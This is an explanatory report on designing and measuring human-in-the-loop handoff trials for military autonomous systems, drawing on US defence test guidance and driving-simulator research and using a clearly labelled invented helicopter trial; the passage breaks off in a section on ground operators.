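# Measuring handoff quality in human-in-the-loop trials of military autonomy

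## What a handoff trial has to measure

A handoff is a transfer of control between a person and an automated system, in either direction. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle that pulls over when it detects a road crew ahead. A remote operator takes control, steers it through the one open lane, and then returns it to automatic driving. A handoff that gives control to the person, like the first of these two, is a takeover. A takeover request is the automation's signal to the operator to take control, such as a tone or a warning light.

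Testers study these handoffs in human-in-the-loop trials, in which people operate the system or a simulator of it and their actions change what happens next. Testers script the handoffs because unscripted ones would be too rare, and their conditions too different, to compare. They decide beforehand where each handoff happens, what triggers it, and what the vehicle and operator are doing at that moment. They do not tell the operator when to expect it.

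In the phrase "human-in-the-loop trial", "human in the loop" means only that a live person takes part. The term has a narrower meaning in American defence writing. The guidebook uses it for a system that recommends actions and waits for a person to approve or reject them. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when necessary, and a system with the human "out of the loop" runs without oversight. One system may move between all three during a mission.

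### Why testing the parts is not enough

In a hypothetical case, a helicopter is flying itself up a valley at 200 feet with a pilot on board. In separate tests, the automation held its route and reported every sensor fault within a second, and the pilot cleared every ridge by hand. A sensor fails, and the takeover request sounds on time, 20 seconds before the last moment she could avoid the ground. She has been on the radio for the past 15 minutes. She takes the stick within three seconds, finds the aircraft in a left turn she did not expect, and rolls it level. The automation had begun that turn to go around a ridge. The helicopter is now flying straight at the ridge, and she sees it too late to climb.

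The automation and the pilot were tested separately, and neither set of tests covered the time between the warning and the pilot taking control, so nobody had tested whether she would know why the aircraft was turning.

The scene is invented, but defence analysts have made the same argument about human-machine teams in general. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue that measuring the machine and the operator separately is insufficient, because nobody can predict a team's performance from what they know about its members. They add that mission outcomes alone will not reveal a team's weak points. In the invented scene, the same muddled takeover would have been recorded as a success if the ridge had been lower. The briefing draws on earlier research and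 reports no new trial, so it gives a reason to test the transfer but does not estimate how often transfers go wrong.

A case in the guidebook comes closer to evidence. Bowers and Thomas (2023) described preparations for flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before the flights, a team of experts applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts map who or what can issue each command, then ask how a missing, unwanted or badly timed command could cause harm. The team found that the procedures for handing control between human and autonomy were ambiguous in some cases, and that the "safety transition maneuver" from autonomy to human might not be safe. In all, they uncovered 50 further safety-critical issues and processed 49 changes to the test procedures. The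 guidebook does not break down the 50 issues, so the share that concerned handoffs is unknown, and the team did the analysis on paper, without observing operators. Still, the ambiguities had remained after the required reviews.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

The pilot in the valley lacked situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. She perceived the left turn correctly but did not understand that it was there to avoid a ridge, so she could not project where level flight would take her. A tester who asked her only about the aircraft's attitude and heading would have given her full marks. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measures at all three levels.

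The pilot's trouble started well before the warning. A pilot who flies by hand picks up information as she flies. She feels the wind through her corrections and knows the reason for each turn because she chose it. Under automation, she has to look for this information on the displays while also attending to the radio and the map. She is also physically less ready to take over, with her hands off the controls and her eyes inside the cockpit. Human-factors researchers call this loss of awareness and readiness under automation the out-of-the-loop problem.

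The out-of-the-loop problem is easily confused with the guidebook's "human out of the loop", an operating mode that somebody selects. The problem is a condition that a person drifts into. It can badly affect a pilot whose formal duty is to monitor the automation, a role the guidebook would class as "on the loop".

In a trial, the minutes before the takeover request matter as much as the seconds after it. If testers switch the automation on, wait half a minute and then sound the warning, the pilot has had little time to lose track of anything, so the results will make the system look better than it is.

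### The example trial

The numbers here come from an invented trial, called the example trial. They make the measures easier to judge, but they are not evidence about real pilots.

An optionally piloted helicopter, which can fly with or without a pilot at the controls, follows a low-level route under automation in a flight simulator. At scripted points, a takeover request sounds and the pilot must take control. Each of 24 pilots makes 6 scored takeovers, for a total of 144. Between takeovers, the pilot hands control back to the automation, but the testers do not score those transfers.

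Time available runs from the takeover request to the last moment when an operator's input can still prevent the harm, which in this case is flying into rising ground. In every scored takeover it is 20 seconds, during which a helicopter at 100 knots covers about 1,030 metres. The 20 seconds include everything the pilot has to do, including working out what is going on. A pilot who first moves the stick after 8 seconds has 12 left to make the input that clears the ridge. Whether 144 takeovers are enough depends on how rare failures are and how similar each pilot's six attempts are.

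In March 2026 the US Army received a real aircraft of this kind, its first optionally piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk. In the Department of War's *Army Aviation Takes Major Leap With Delivery of First Autonomous-Ready Black Hawk* (the Department of Defense now uses that name), officials say that the coming tests will check how well people can control the helicopter from the ground and how well it performs complex missions independently. They do not mention tests of the transfer between a pilot on board and the automation, but a news article may not list every planned test, and the Army may well intend to run them. Lockheed Martin (2026), whose subsidiary Sikorsky makes the autonomy system, writes of the Army's commitment to platforms that can "seamlessly transition between manned, optionally piloted and fully autonomous modes". "Seamlessly" is the manufacturer's description of a goal, and a handoff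 trial has to define it in measurable quantities.

### Four families of measures

**Response latency** is the time from the takeover request to a specified operator action, such as the first purposeful control input. Testers have to specify the action because touching the stick, pressing the automation disconnect button and making the first useful correction happen at different times. Latency is the easiest of the four measures to record, but it does not show whether the operator did the right thing.

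**Awareness recovery time** is how long the pilot takes to catch up with the situation after a takeover. Testers measure it with probes, which are questions with checkable answers, such as which way the valley bends next. The best-known procedure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), freezes the simulation and hides the displays while the pilot answers. Awareness counts as recovered once probe scores come within a stated distance of the scores of operators who had control throughout, since even those operators get some questions wrong.

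**Control-input quality** is how accurate, smooth and safe the operator's inputs are after a takeover, compared with the same operator's ordinary manual control. Without that baseline, a pilot's usual rough flying would look like an effect of the handoff.

**Errors** are wrong or missing actions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis can help find them because it sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds, all of which can occur in a takeover. A pilot may fail to take control, take it when the automation should have kept it, act too late or in the wrong order, or let go too soon. Some errors are harmless. A handoff counts as a failure if it breaches a criterion fixed before the trial, such as a missed time limit, confusion over who has control, or a broken safety margin (the distance or time left before the aircraft would have crossed a harmful limit).

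These families can give conflicting results for the same event. The three invented takeovers below are from the example trial. In them, the testers can measure each pilot's awareness directly, which they cannot do in practice.

| | Pilot A | Pilot B | Pilot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purposeful input | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Awareness 10 seconds after that input | Knows height and speed, has not noticed the ridge | Knows the terrain, the route and the fault | Knows the terrain, the route and the fault |
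| Control inputs | Abrupt climb, 150 feet past the intended height | As smooth as in ordinary flying | As smooth as in ordinary flying |
| Errors | None | None | Presses the wrong switch and re-engages the faulty automation for two seconds |

All three helicopters clear the ridge, so a trial that recorded only outcomes would score the pilots equally. Pilot A would rank first if the trial recorded only latency. But A pulled up out of habit, without knowing the ridge was there, and the same reflex might have killed him in a valley where he needed to turn. Pilot C did nearly everything well, and the designers would learn of a badly placed switch only if the trial counted errors.

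Pilot B took 9 seconds because he looked before he moved, which was a sound use of the time with 20 seconds available. If the ridge had been 8 seconds away, he would have hit it and Pilot A would have survived. Latency therefore has to be judged against the time available, and the shorter that time is, the more a quick but uninformed response may be worth having.

Most of this overlaps with what Wojton and colleagues recommend. Their tables list situation awareness, timeliness and error rates among the measures for the human member of a team. For the whole team, they add role clarity, which covers whether each member keeps track of assigned duties and the limits on its own actions. Their human measures do not list control-input quality separately. Many teams would not need that measure. For example, a person who directs a search drone from a map never touches its flight controls. But a trial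 in which a pilot takes over a helicopter at 200 feet would need it, because the pilot handles the controls directly.

### What US guidance asks of testers

Two official U.S. documents are directly relevant to handoffs. One governs operational testing, which examines whether a system is effective and suitable for its missions in realistic conditions. The other gives guidance on developmental testing, which happens earlier, while engineers can still change the design.

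The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under human-machine integration, testers must evaluate "the user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected" system behaviour to prevent unintended results. They must also evaluate how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when the system leaves the conditions in which its performance is known. Together, these two requirements nearly describe a takeover, although the manual's list does not use the word. Every program's test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming.

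The same list includes "response time" and "workload", which measure the system, though a reader could mistake them for measures of the operator. The manual defines response time as how quickly the system responds to its user or other inputs, and workload as how much work the system can handle. A program could report both and still have no data on how long a pilot needs to take control.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error against a reward), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for those methods mature. Until then, testers cannot use it for a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

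No amendment to the manual had appeared by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries as late as July 10, 2026, still shows the manual with its original date and no changes. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from GAO, the audit office that serves Congress, made 13 recommendations on how the department tests weapons, and by March 2026 officials planned to revise the department-wide test policies by the end of that year. The recommendations are about involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and collecting user feedback, so there is no particular reason to expect them to lead to rules on handoffs.

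The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 gives more direct guidance, advising testers to evaluate a system with and without human interaction and to test the transitions between the three levels of human involvement as a scenario unfolds. According to the guidebook, smooth transitions from no human involvement to a human in the loop at critical times can be key to whether a system is trustworthy. It also recommends testing what happens when the system needs a human to intervene and nobody does. For systems with a human on the loop, it recommends testing the alert and the person's response together, which the separate tests in the valley did not do.

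The guidebook describes the Pentagon's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature", and warns that traditional measures such as reaction time or accuracy may miss much of how people perform in complex settings. It also warns that human-factors solutions from commercial fields are difficult to apply to military autonomy. This matters here because much of the evidence on takeovers comes from drivers of automated cars.

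Neither the manual's procedures nor the guidebook's sections on human-autonomy teaming set a numerical threshold for a handoff, such as a maximum latency, a minimum awareness score or a tolerable failure rate. The guidebook's general discussion of policy suggests why officials might prefer not to set one. Numbers go out of date as technology advances, and they are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Pilot A shows how that could happen with handoffs. If the Army required a first input within 3 seconds, a contractor could meet the requirement with a louder alarm and a crew trained to grab the stick, and the pilots might understand less than before.

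The people who run each trial therefore have to choose its thresholds. In the example trial, the 20-second threshold comes from the helicopter's speed and the shape of the ground, so it would be different in another valley. Testers need to write the thresholds down before the first pilot flies, because once they have seen the results they will be tempted to choose ones the system meets.

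## Designing the scripted handoffs

Testers who script a handoff choose which way control passes, who starts the transfer, what warning the operator gets and how much time there is for the transfer. Each choice affects the scores, so two trials of the same helicopter could produce quite different results.

*Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, is a detailed checklist of such choices for designing takeover experiments with drivers.

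### Who starts the transfer, and with what warning

Takeovers and transfers to the automation need separate scripts and scores because their risks differ. In a takeover, the pilot has to catch up with the situation. When she gives control away, she already knows the situation, but she may let go before the automation has engaged, or expect it to climb over a ridge when she has only set it to hold height. A single average for both directions could hide a serious problem in one of them.

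Either side can start a takeover. A pilot may take control because she feels like flying, or because the automation has missed an obstacle or shut down without telling her. ISO calls these optional and mandatory transitions. A pilot who chooses her moment has usually looked outside first, so a script full of optional takeovers will produce good scores and reveal little about emergencies. (A US Army study, described later, covers both voluntary and forced handoffs.)

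The human and the machine can also share the decision to hand over control. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a flight-simulator testbed from the French air force academy's research centre, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence company Thales. In one mode, the software recommends taking over altitude and heading, and the pilot accepts or refuses. Testers of such a system have to decide how to score a refusal, since refusing may be the right choice.

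A handoff announced in the briefing, for example as coming after the second waypoint, tests whether the pilot can carry out the procedure, while an unannounced one tests whether she can do it when her mind is on something else. What the briefing tells pilots about the automation's limits may also affect scores, but the evidence is mixed. ISO cites some studies in which this knowledge influenced takeovers and others in which instructions had little effect. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021), a review of 36 papers, describes an experiment by DeGuzman and colleagues in which drivers who met a known limit watched the road more beforehand and took over faster than those who met an unforeseen malfunction.

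The warning may be correct, late, missing or false. A late warning tests the same response as a correct one, but gives the pilot less time to make it. A missing warning tests whether the pilot notices the fault at all, and it leaves testers with no takeover request to start timing from. Soares and colleagues started timing such cases when the danger became visible. The result is still called a takeover time, but it includes the time to notice the danger and excludes the time to interpret an alarm, so testers should not pool it with responses to a request.

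### What comes before the request

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time available. Soares and colleagues collected 150 average takeover times, three-quarters of them between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. The slowest cluster of results averaged 3.2 seconds and had the most time available, 8.8 seconds on average. Those drivers were not necessarily worse, because with less reason to hurry, some may have looked before they moved, as Pilot B did. In one of the reviewed experiments, by Wan and Wu, the chance of a crash levelled off near zero once drivers had more than 10 seconds. Designers of a helicopter trial cannot use that figure, because a driver in trouble can usually brake, while a pilot in a valley has to find a flight path that clears the ground.

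The example trial gives pilots 20 seconds for every takeover to keep the takeovers comparable, so it cannot show how pilots would manage with 10. Testers could add shorter times, and deliberately harder scenarios can also help estimate failure rates, but each added condition divides the 144 takeovers into smaller groups.

What the operator is doing when the request arrives can matter as much as the time. Zeeb and colleagues found that drivers reacted more slowly when they held a tablet than when it was fixed to the dashboard. ISO lists other delays, such as finding somewhere to put the object down, taking off reading glasses or sitting up from a reclined seat. But keeping the operator idle does not always improve the takeover. Wu and colleagues found that a secondary task kept younger drivers less drowsy without harming their takeovers, but made older drivers' takeovers worse.

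Radio calls, map updates and messages to the ground force are sensible tasks for the helicopter trial because they are already part of the job. Testers should require and score them. If the tasks are optional, cautious pilots will drop them to watch the automation, and the trial will end up comparing pilots' temperaments. Stopping the tasks just before the takeover request, as one of the reviewed driving experiments did, removes much of the distraction the trial needs.

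Takeovers tend to be worse after longer stretches of automation. Bourrelly and colleagues found slower reactions and sharper avoidance manoeuvres after a long automated drive. Feldhütter and colleagues found no significant difference between a more tiring and a less tiring condition, possibly because drivers in the more tiring condition had relaxed, or had dozed and woken refreshed. A trial should therefore record both how long the automation had been flying and how alert each pilot was.

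The last choice is the state of the aircraft. An experiment by Louw and colleagues recorded more lane departures on curves than on straight roads, and a helicopter is likewise harder to take over in a turn than in level flight. Testers also need to decide what the automation does after the takeover request. ISO notes that some driving systems disengage at once, while more capable ones keep driving until the person takes over and stop the vehicle safely if nobody does. If the automation holds the helicopter steady, the pilot can look around before touching the stick. If it disengages immediately, a slow response lets the aircraft drift, and her control inputs will look worse for reasons that have little to do with her flying.

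### The first surprise

Until the first unexpected takeover, the pilot has only seen the automation work. Afterwards she knows what the alarm sounds like, how to respond and that she may have to take over again. Researchers use the term "first-failure effect" for the poor response to the first failure after a period of faultless operation.

Test-track experiments at Volvo show how strong such expectations can be. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each spent 30 minutes in a car that steered itself and kept its distance behind a lead car, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, and was told to supervise throughout. Then the lead car swerved and revealed a balloon car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The car braked by itself for 30 of the drivers but not for the other 76, of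 whom 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Sixty of those 76 had taken a half-hour class explaining that the car could not detect objects on the road, and 16 of the 60 still crashed. Reminders to keep both hands on the wheel did not visibly help. Nine of the 30 drivers who received them crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who received only reminders to watch the road, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. In interviews, many of the drivers who crashed said that they had expected the car to act, or had realised too late that it would not. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object, although they gave these ratings after the event.

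Two features of these experiments limit what a helicopter tester can conclude from them. The drivers had to realize without an alarm that the car was not going to act, which is harder than responding to one. No group encountered the bag while driving manually, so the experiments do not show how many of the 21 would have crashed anyway.

In an earlier laboratory study, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor an automated system that failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, whether they had a simple task or a complex one combined with other work. People who had only the complex task caught it equally well early and late. Participants only had to detect the failure, not recover an aircraft. Still, a pilot who handles the radio and the map while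 the automation flies is most like the participants with several tasks, so an early takeover request would probably make her look more capable than she is.

Takeovers are usually faster when the person has already taken over once in the same experiment, according to a review by Zhang and colleagues that Soares and colleagues summarise. The benefit may not extend to a different kind of problem. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes, and 6 of 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag. If the drift had made them trust the car less, the effect was weak or had worn off, though 16 drivers are too few to be sure.

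Pooling first and later takeovers can hide the most important result, the failure rate on first exposure. Suppose that in the example trial 6 of the 24 pilots fail their first takeover (25%), and that pilots fail 6 of the 120 later takeovers (5%). The pooled rate is 12 out of 144, or 8.3%, which represents neither situation. A crew that meets a real fault once in several years will be in the same position as a pilot facing a first takeover. The trial report should give the first-exposure result separately, and the trial team should commit to this in the plan before anyone flies.

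First exposures are also limited, because each pilot supplies only one. Flying the same 24 people again adds none, so a tester who needs more must recruit more pilots. To compare an early first failure with a late one, the tester needs different people in each group. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of 40 drivers, did this by having some meet the failure at the beginning of a drive and the others at the end.

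Nearly all the experiments that Soares and colleagues reviewed gave drivers a practice session, which usually included taking control and giving it back. Pilots need this too, or the trial will measure their unfamiliarity with the switches. But practice can also make the first takeover in the trial less surprising, so pilots can train with announced takeovers in level flight and meet an unannounced one only when scoring starts.

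### Keeping later handoffs unpredictable

After the first takeover, every pilot knows what the trial is about. Testers cannot make pilots forget this, but they can keep them from predicting the next request.

Pilots can sometimes predict a randomly timed request from how long they have waited. If a request always comes at a random moment between minutes 10 and 20 of a run, a pilot who reaches minute 19 without one knows that it will come within the next 60 seconds. Testers can prevent this by giving every minute after the tenth the same chance of a request, say 10%, and ending the run at minute 30 whether or not one has come. About 12% of runs (0.9^20) will then have no request. Testers can also add more runs without requests, so that even a long wait does not guarantee one.

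In the example trial, each pilot flies ten automated runs. Six contain a scored takeover, three are uneventful and one contains a false alarm, in which the takeover request sounds but nothing is wrong. Each pilot's first run is uneventful and lasts 30 minutes. No request comes in the first 10 minutes of any later run, so each pilot sees at least 40 minutes of faultless automation before her first takeover.

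Trials should use false alarms sparingly. They stop pilots from treating each request as proof of danger, but they also teach pilots to doubt the system. One false alarm among seven requests is a rate of 14%, and if the real helicopter's rate is far lower, the trial will make pilots more sceptical than crews in service would be. A false alarm should never come before the first genuine request, because pilots would then have already experienced a request when the genuine one arrived.

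The faults have to vary. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a driving study, points out that participants who meet the same few failures repeatedly may become highly practised at just those failures. Including events that turn out to be harmless also helps. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, included some pedestrians who stepped into the road and some who did not, and both groups walked identically until they reached its edge.

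Takeover requests that seem varied can all have the same correct response. The drive in *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* contained four situations that the automation handled and four takeover requests, each meant to call for an original response. Yet braking was the right response to all four requests, so an observant driver could have learned to brake at the sound of the alarm. In a helicopter script, the right response should be to climb in one takeover, turn in another, and continue what the automation was doing in a third.

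The order of the situations also needs care, because pilots improve with practice and grow tired. With six takeover situations and 24 pilots, testers can write six different orders and give each to four pilots, so that each situation appears in each position for four pilots. If every pilot met a difficult situation last, practice could make it seem easier than it is. In the STAR-SKY pilot study, pilots flew each of three modes twice, with new map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies so that they could not repeat what they remembered. Average performance rose from 64% without assistance to 81% with a conventional autopilot and 89% with the software's recommendations. Paul and colleagues list the sessions in that order for both rounds. If the pilots flew them that way, practice could account for part of the improvement, because the more automated modes came later in each round.

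### Simulators, hidden humans and safety pilots

A desktop simulator, with a joystick and ordinary monitors, is cheap enough for many pilots and many repetitions. It can show whether pilots understand an alarm message or confuse two modes, but not whether they reach for the wrong switch in a dark cockpit or feel that the aircraft is turning. A full-mission simulator adds a replica cockpit, a wide outside view and the mission's other tasks. Some full-mission simulators also move. Measuring control-input quality requires a simulator close to this, since the feel of the stick is part of what the trial measures.

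The review by Soares and colleagues appears to show that cheap simulators make drivers' takeovers look better than they are. They sorted the 150 results into four clusters by the conditions of each experiment. The cluster containing mostly low-fidelity simulators, built from gaming wheels and ordinary monitors, had no crashes and an average takeover time of 1.55 seconds, compared with 2.5 to 3.2 seconds in the others.

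The simulators may have had little to do with it. In that cluster, 73% of the results came from experiments without a takeover request, so timing started at a different event, and 53% came from drivers with no secondary task. The crash figure is based on four results. The size of the cluster is also uncertain. One of the review's tables gives 15 results and another gives 57, but only 15 is consistent with the review's overall average of 2.61 seconds.

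The other clusters make fidelity an even less likely explanation. Two of them used mainly high-fidelity simulators and had almost the same takeover times, but their crash rates were 15.4% and 1.7%. Compulsory secondary tasks were more common in the cluster with more crashes. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate such influences. To isolate fidelity, testers would have to run the same script in both kinds of simulator and assign pilots at random. Soares and colleagues also note that people in even the best simulator know they cannot be hurt, which may remove some of the urgency.

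When the automation does not exist yet, a person can secretly play its part in what researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021) reports one at the Naval Postgraduate School, in which 20 participants fought a simulated forest fire with the help of what they believed was software. A member of the research team in the next room followed a script and answered them by text. The supposed software became more capable over three ten-minute scenarios. The median number of tasks that participants delegated rose from 14 in the first scenario to 20.5 in the third, because they could put several tasks into one message. All participants met the three levels in the same order, so learning may explain some of the changes, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment covered delegating tasks to automation but included no emergency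 takeovers.

The most useful lesson for handoff trials from Brown and colleagues' study was unplanned. The hidden assistant reported a second fire in a chat window that made no sound, and only 4 of the first 10 participants noticed the message. The others thought they had finished, and their reported workload fell. For the next 10 participants, a supervisor in the room pointed out the message to anyone who had missed it. Brown and colleagues suspect that some of this second group paid less attention to the window because they expected to be told.

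A hidden human works well for this kind of question, in which messages pass back and forth over minutes. It works much less well for a low-level helicopter takeover, because exactly how the flight controller releases a turning aircraft is part of the test, and a person cannot imitate that precisely or repeat it identically for 24 pilots. Testers who use a hidden human should script and log both the delays and the replies.

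Live trials bring back real motion, weather and some fear, but they need somebody who can step in. In 2023 the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA flew practice dogfights between an F-16 with a human pilot and the X-62A, a modified F-16 under AI control. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off. DARPA reported that they never needed to do so during the dogfights, which is encouraging about the AI but left no emergency takeovers to score. Safety pilots are also poor stand-ins for an ordinary crew, because their whole job is to watch the automation and they are unlikely to have lost track of what it is doing.

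In a handoff trial, the safety pilot would sit beside the pilot under test, which creates a different gap in the data. Suppose the safety pilot in a live version of the example trial must act by second 15 to leave time for a recovery. A pilot who would have started a good climb at second 16 then looks the same in the log as one who would never have responded. The trial cannot measure responses slower than 15 seconds, late recoveries or the true rate of crashes. Testers should decide beforehand whether each intervention counts as a failure, and record the height, speed and distance to the ground when it happened. The same applies to automatic protection. In the color-themed study, the car braked by itself when a collision was less than two seconds away, so no driver could crash, however badly the takeover went.

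The safety pilot may also change how the tested pilot behaves. The Volvo car carried a backup safety driver, and some participants who hit the garbage bag said afterwards that this was a controlled test and that a crash would probably not have been dangerous. A pilot with a colleague at the second set of controls might reason the same way, or she might monitor the automation more carefully than she would alone because her colleague is watching.

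Live trials can still surprise participants. In *Do you trust me?*, a test-track study of automated evasive manoeuvres, experimenters told drivers they would do a few more laps to experience everything the system could do. While the car was out of sight, an experimenter placed a box on the road. A second experimenter, in the back seat, triggered the manoeuvre when the car passed a landmark about 78 metres from the box. A helicopter trial could use a similar cover story at a safe height, with a ridge that exists only in the navigation data.

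### A script for one takeover

Each pilot in the example trial also flies manual baseline runs, in which she has control from the start and meets the same kind of ridge at the same height and speed. Without these runs, testers could not separate the effect of the handoff from the difficulty of the valley. In the hazard-perception study, which made the same kind of comparison, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision under automation than when driving by hand. The baseline valley should be a mirror image of the scored one, so that the pilot does not learn the route.

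The baseline runs should not fall between automated runs. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that reallocating tasks between person and machine during a session could improve people's monitoring of the automation. Hand flying in the middle of the example trial might therefore make the pilots more alert. Twelve pilots fly their baseline runs before all their automated runs, twelve fly them afterwards, and the testers check whether the two groups differ.

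The script below is for one scored takeover, with times counted from the takeover request.

| Time | What happens | What the testers log |
|---|---|---|
| −22 minutes | The automation takes control at 200 feet and 100 knots | Time of engagement, mode on the display |
| −22 minutes to 0 | The pilot answers radio calls and updates the map, and nobody mentions a takeover | Answers and delays, direction of gaze, position of hands |
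| −6 seconds | The automation begins a gentle left turn around a ridge | Bank angle, heading, position |
| 0 | The terrain sensor fails, a tone sounds and a light comes on; the automation holds the turn until the pilot takes control | Moment the tone and the light reach the pilot |
| 0 to 20 seconds | The pilot must continue the turn until she is past the ridge, then level out along the valley | Hands on stick, disconnect button, every control movement, speech |
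| 20 seconds | Last moment at which an input can keep an untouched helicopter off the opposite slope | Distance and height remaining |
| 20 seconds to 3 minutes | The pilot flies the valley by hand, without help | Flight path, control movements, switch errors |
| 3 minutes | The pilot returns control to the automation, and the run continues | Time of re-engagement, mode on the display |

Levelling out at once is the wrong reaction here, as it was for the pilot in the valley. The testers calculate the 20 seconds beforehand by letting the simulator fly the turn with nobody at the controls, then working back from the impact to the latest point at which a recovery still succeeds. The run continues after the pilot hands control back, so that pilots don't learn to expect a break after a takeover.

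The simulator, audio system, eye tracker, cameras and radio recorder each log events by their own clock, and these clocks drift apart. The testers can set them all from one time source and then, at the start and end of each run, produce a flash and a click that every device records or receives as an electronic marker. Differences in the logged times show how far the clocks have drifted. The log of the alarm should come from a microphone in the cockpit, because the speaker may sound a noticeable fraction of a second after the computer's command. At 20 frames a second, the slower of the two camera rates in the Volvo experiments, a hand can reach the wheel up to 50 milliseconds before a frame shows it there. That delay hardly matters for a 9-second response, but a half-second error between the alarm log and the stick log would turn Pilot A's 2 seconds into 1.5 or 2.5.

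## Timing the operator's response

Once the clocks are synchronized, testers can describe a takeover as a series of times. The invented log below shows the scripted takeover during the left turn in the example trial.

| Event | What records it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Request issued | Flight computer | 0.0 s |
| Request displayed | Microphone and light sensor in the cockpit | 0.2 s |
| Eyes on the flight display | Eye tracker | 1.1 s |
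| Hand on the stick | Cockpit camera | 2.4 s |
| Automation disengaged | Disconnect button and mode log | 4.1 s |
| First purposeful input | Stick position | 6.8 s |
| Manoeuvre complete | Flight path, once level along the valley | 17.5 s |

The gaps between these times help testers find the cause of a slow response. This pilot looked at the flight display 0.9 seconds after the tone, so the alarm got her attention. She then had her hand on the stick for 1.7 seconds before pressing the disconnect button. If many pilots paused there, the designers would want to know whether the button was hard to find or the pilots were leaving the automation engaged while they looked around.

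The events do not always come in this order. A startled pilot may grab the stick before looking at anything. In some systems, moving the controls disengages the automation, so the two events coincide. The logging software should therefore record each event independently.

### One name for several intervals

Researchers disagree on which event marks the end of the operator's response time. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews 71 papers on cars that let drivers stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. Thirty of the papers timed how long drivers took to switch off the automation, 25 how long they took to begin the first manoeuvre, 14 to return a hand or foot to the controls, and 3 to finish a lane change. Even the term "reaction time" was used inconsistently, with one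 paper measuring it to the start of the manoeuvre and another to the moment the driver's hands were on the wheel.

Papers that timed the first manoeuvre also differed in how large a movement they counted. Their steering thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees of wheel angle, and the most common was 2 degrees. A driver who turns the wheel steadily at 5 degrees a second crosses the lowest threshold after 0.05 seconds and the highest after 2 seconds. Turning twice as fast halves that gap, so a high threshold adds more to the measured response time of drivers who steer gently.

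ISO defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but "start" can be read in two ways. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that some researchers take it to mean physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel, and others the first deliberate input. The review uses deliberate input, partly because two earlier studies had found that the time to get physically ready hardly changes from one scenario to another. A trial that timed only hands on the stick could therefore miss a real difference between two interfaces.

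The invented log gives three quite different latencies, depending on the endpoint.

| The clock stops when | Latency | Time left out of 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| The stick moves by 1% of its travel | 2.6 s | 17.4 s |
| The automation disengages | 4.1 s | 15.9 s |
| The stick moves by 5% of its travel in a useful direction and stays there for half a second | 6.8 s | 13.2 s |

The movement at 2.6 seconds was only the pilot's hand landing on the stick. The 5% rule screens out such bumps, but it can also miss a good response. Because the helicopter is already turning, a pilot who holds the turn well may hardly move the stick and never cross the threshold, so the log would show no response. Testers can avoid this by defining a separate endpoint for each situation. When the right action is to carry on, the endpoint could be disengagement followed by two seconds at a safe angle of bank. For the other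 situations, testers can set the threshold using the baseline runs, which show how far these pilots normally move the stick.

The choice of endpoint can also change which interface looks best. *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, describes a simulation in which pilots of an uncrewed aircraft followed air traffic control instructions. The pilots used an Air Force control station with three control interfaces: an autopilot panel for heading, speed and altitude; a stick and throttle; and an editable route of waypoints.

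| | Autopilot panel | Stick and throttle | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start responding | 1 s | 4 s | 6 s |
| Time to enter the change | 9 s | 1 s | 33 s |
| Total time to comply | 31 s | 27 s | 54 s |

Pilots took their first action soonest with the autopilot panel but had the shortest total time with the stick and throttle. Fern and colleagues report that total times for both were clearly shorter than for the waypoints, but they do not say whether the 4-second difference between the two could be due to chance. The pilots were also following routine instructions rather than taking over from failing automation.

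### Operators on the ground

When the pilot is on the ground, some of the delay has nothing to do with the pilot. Researchers at NASA and California State University, Long Beach, use the term "measured response" for the whole time an uncrewed aircraft takes to answer an air traffic controller. Vu, Morales and colleagues, in *Influence of UAS Pilot Communication and Execution Delay on Controller's Acceptability Ratings*, divide it into four parts:

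- the delay before the pilot starts to reply
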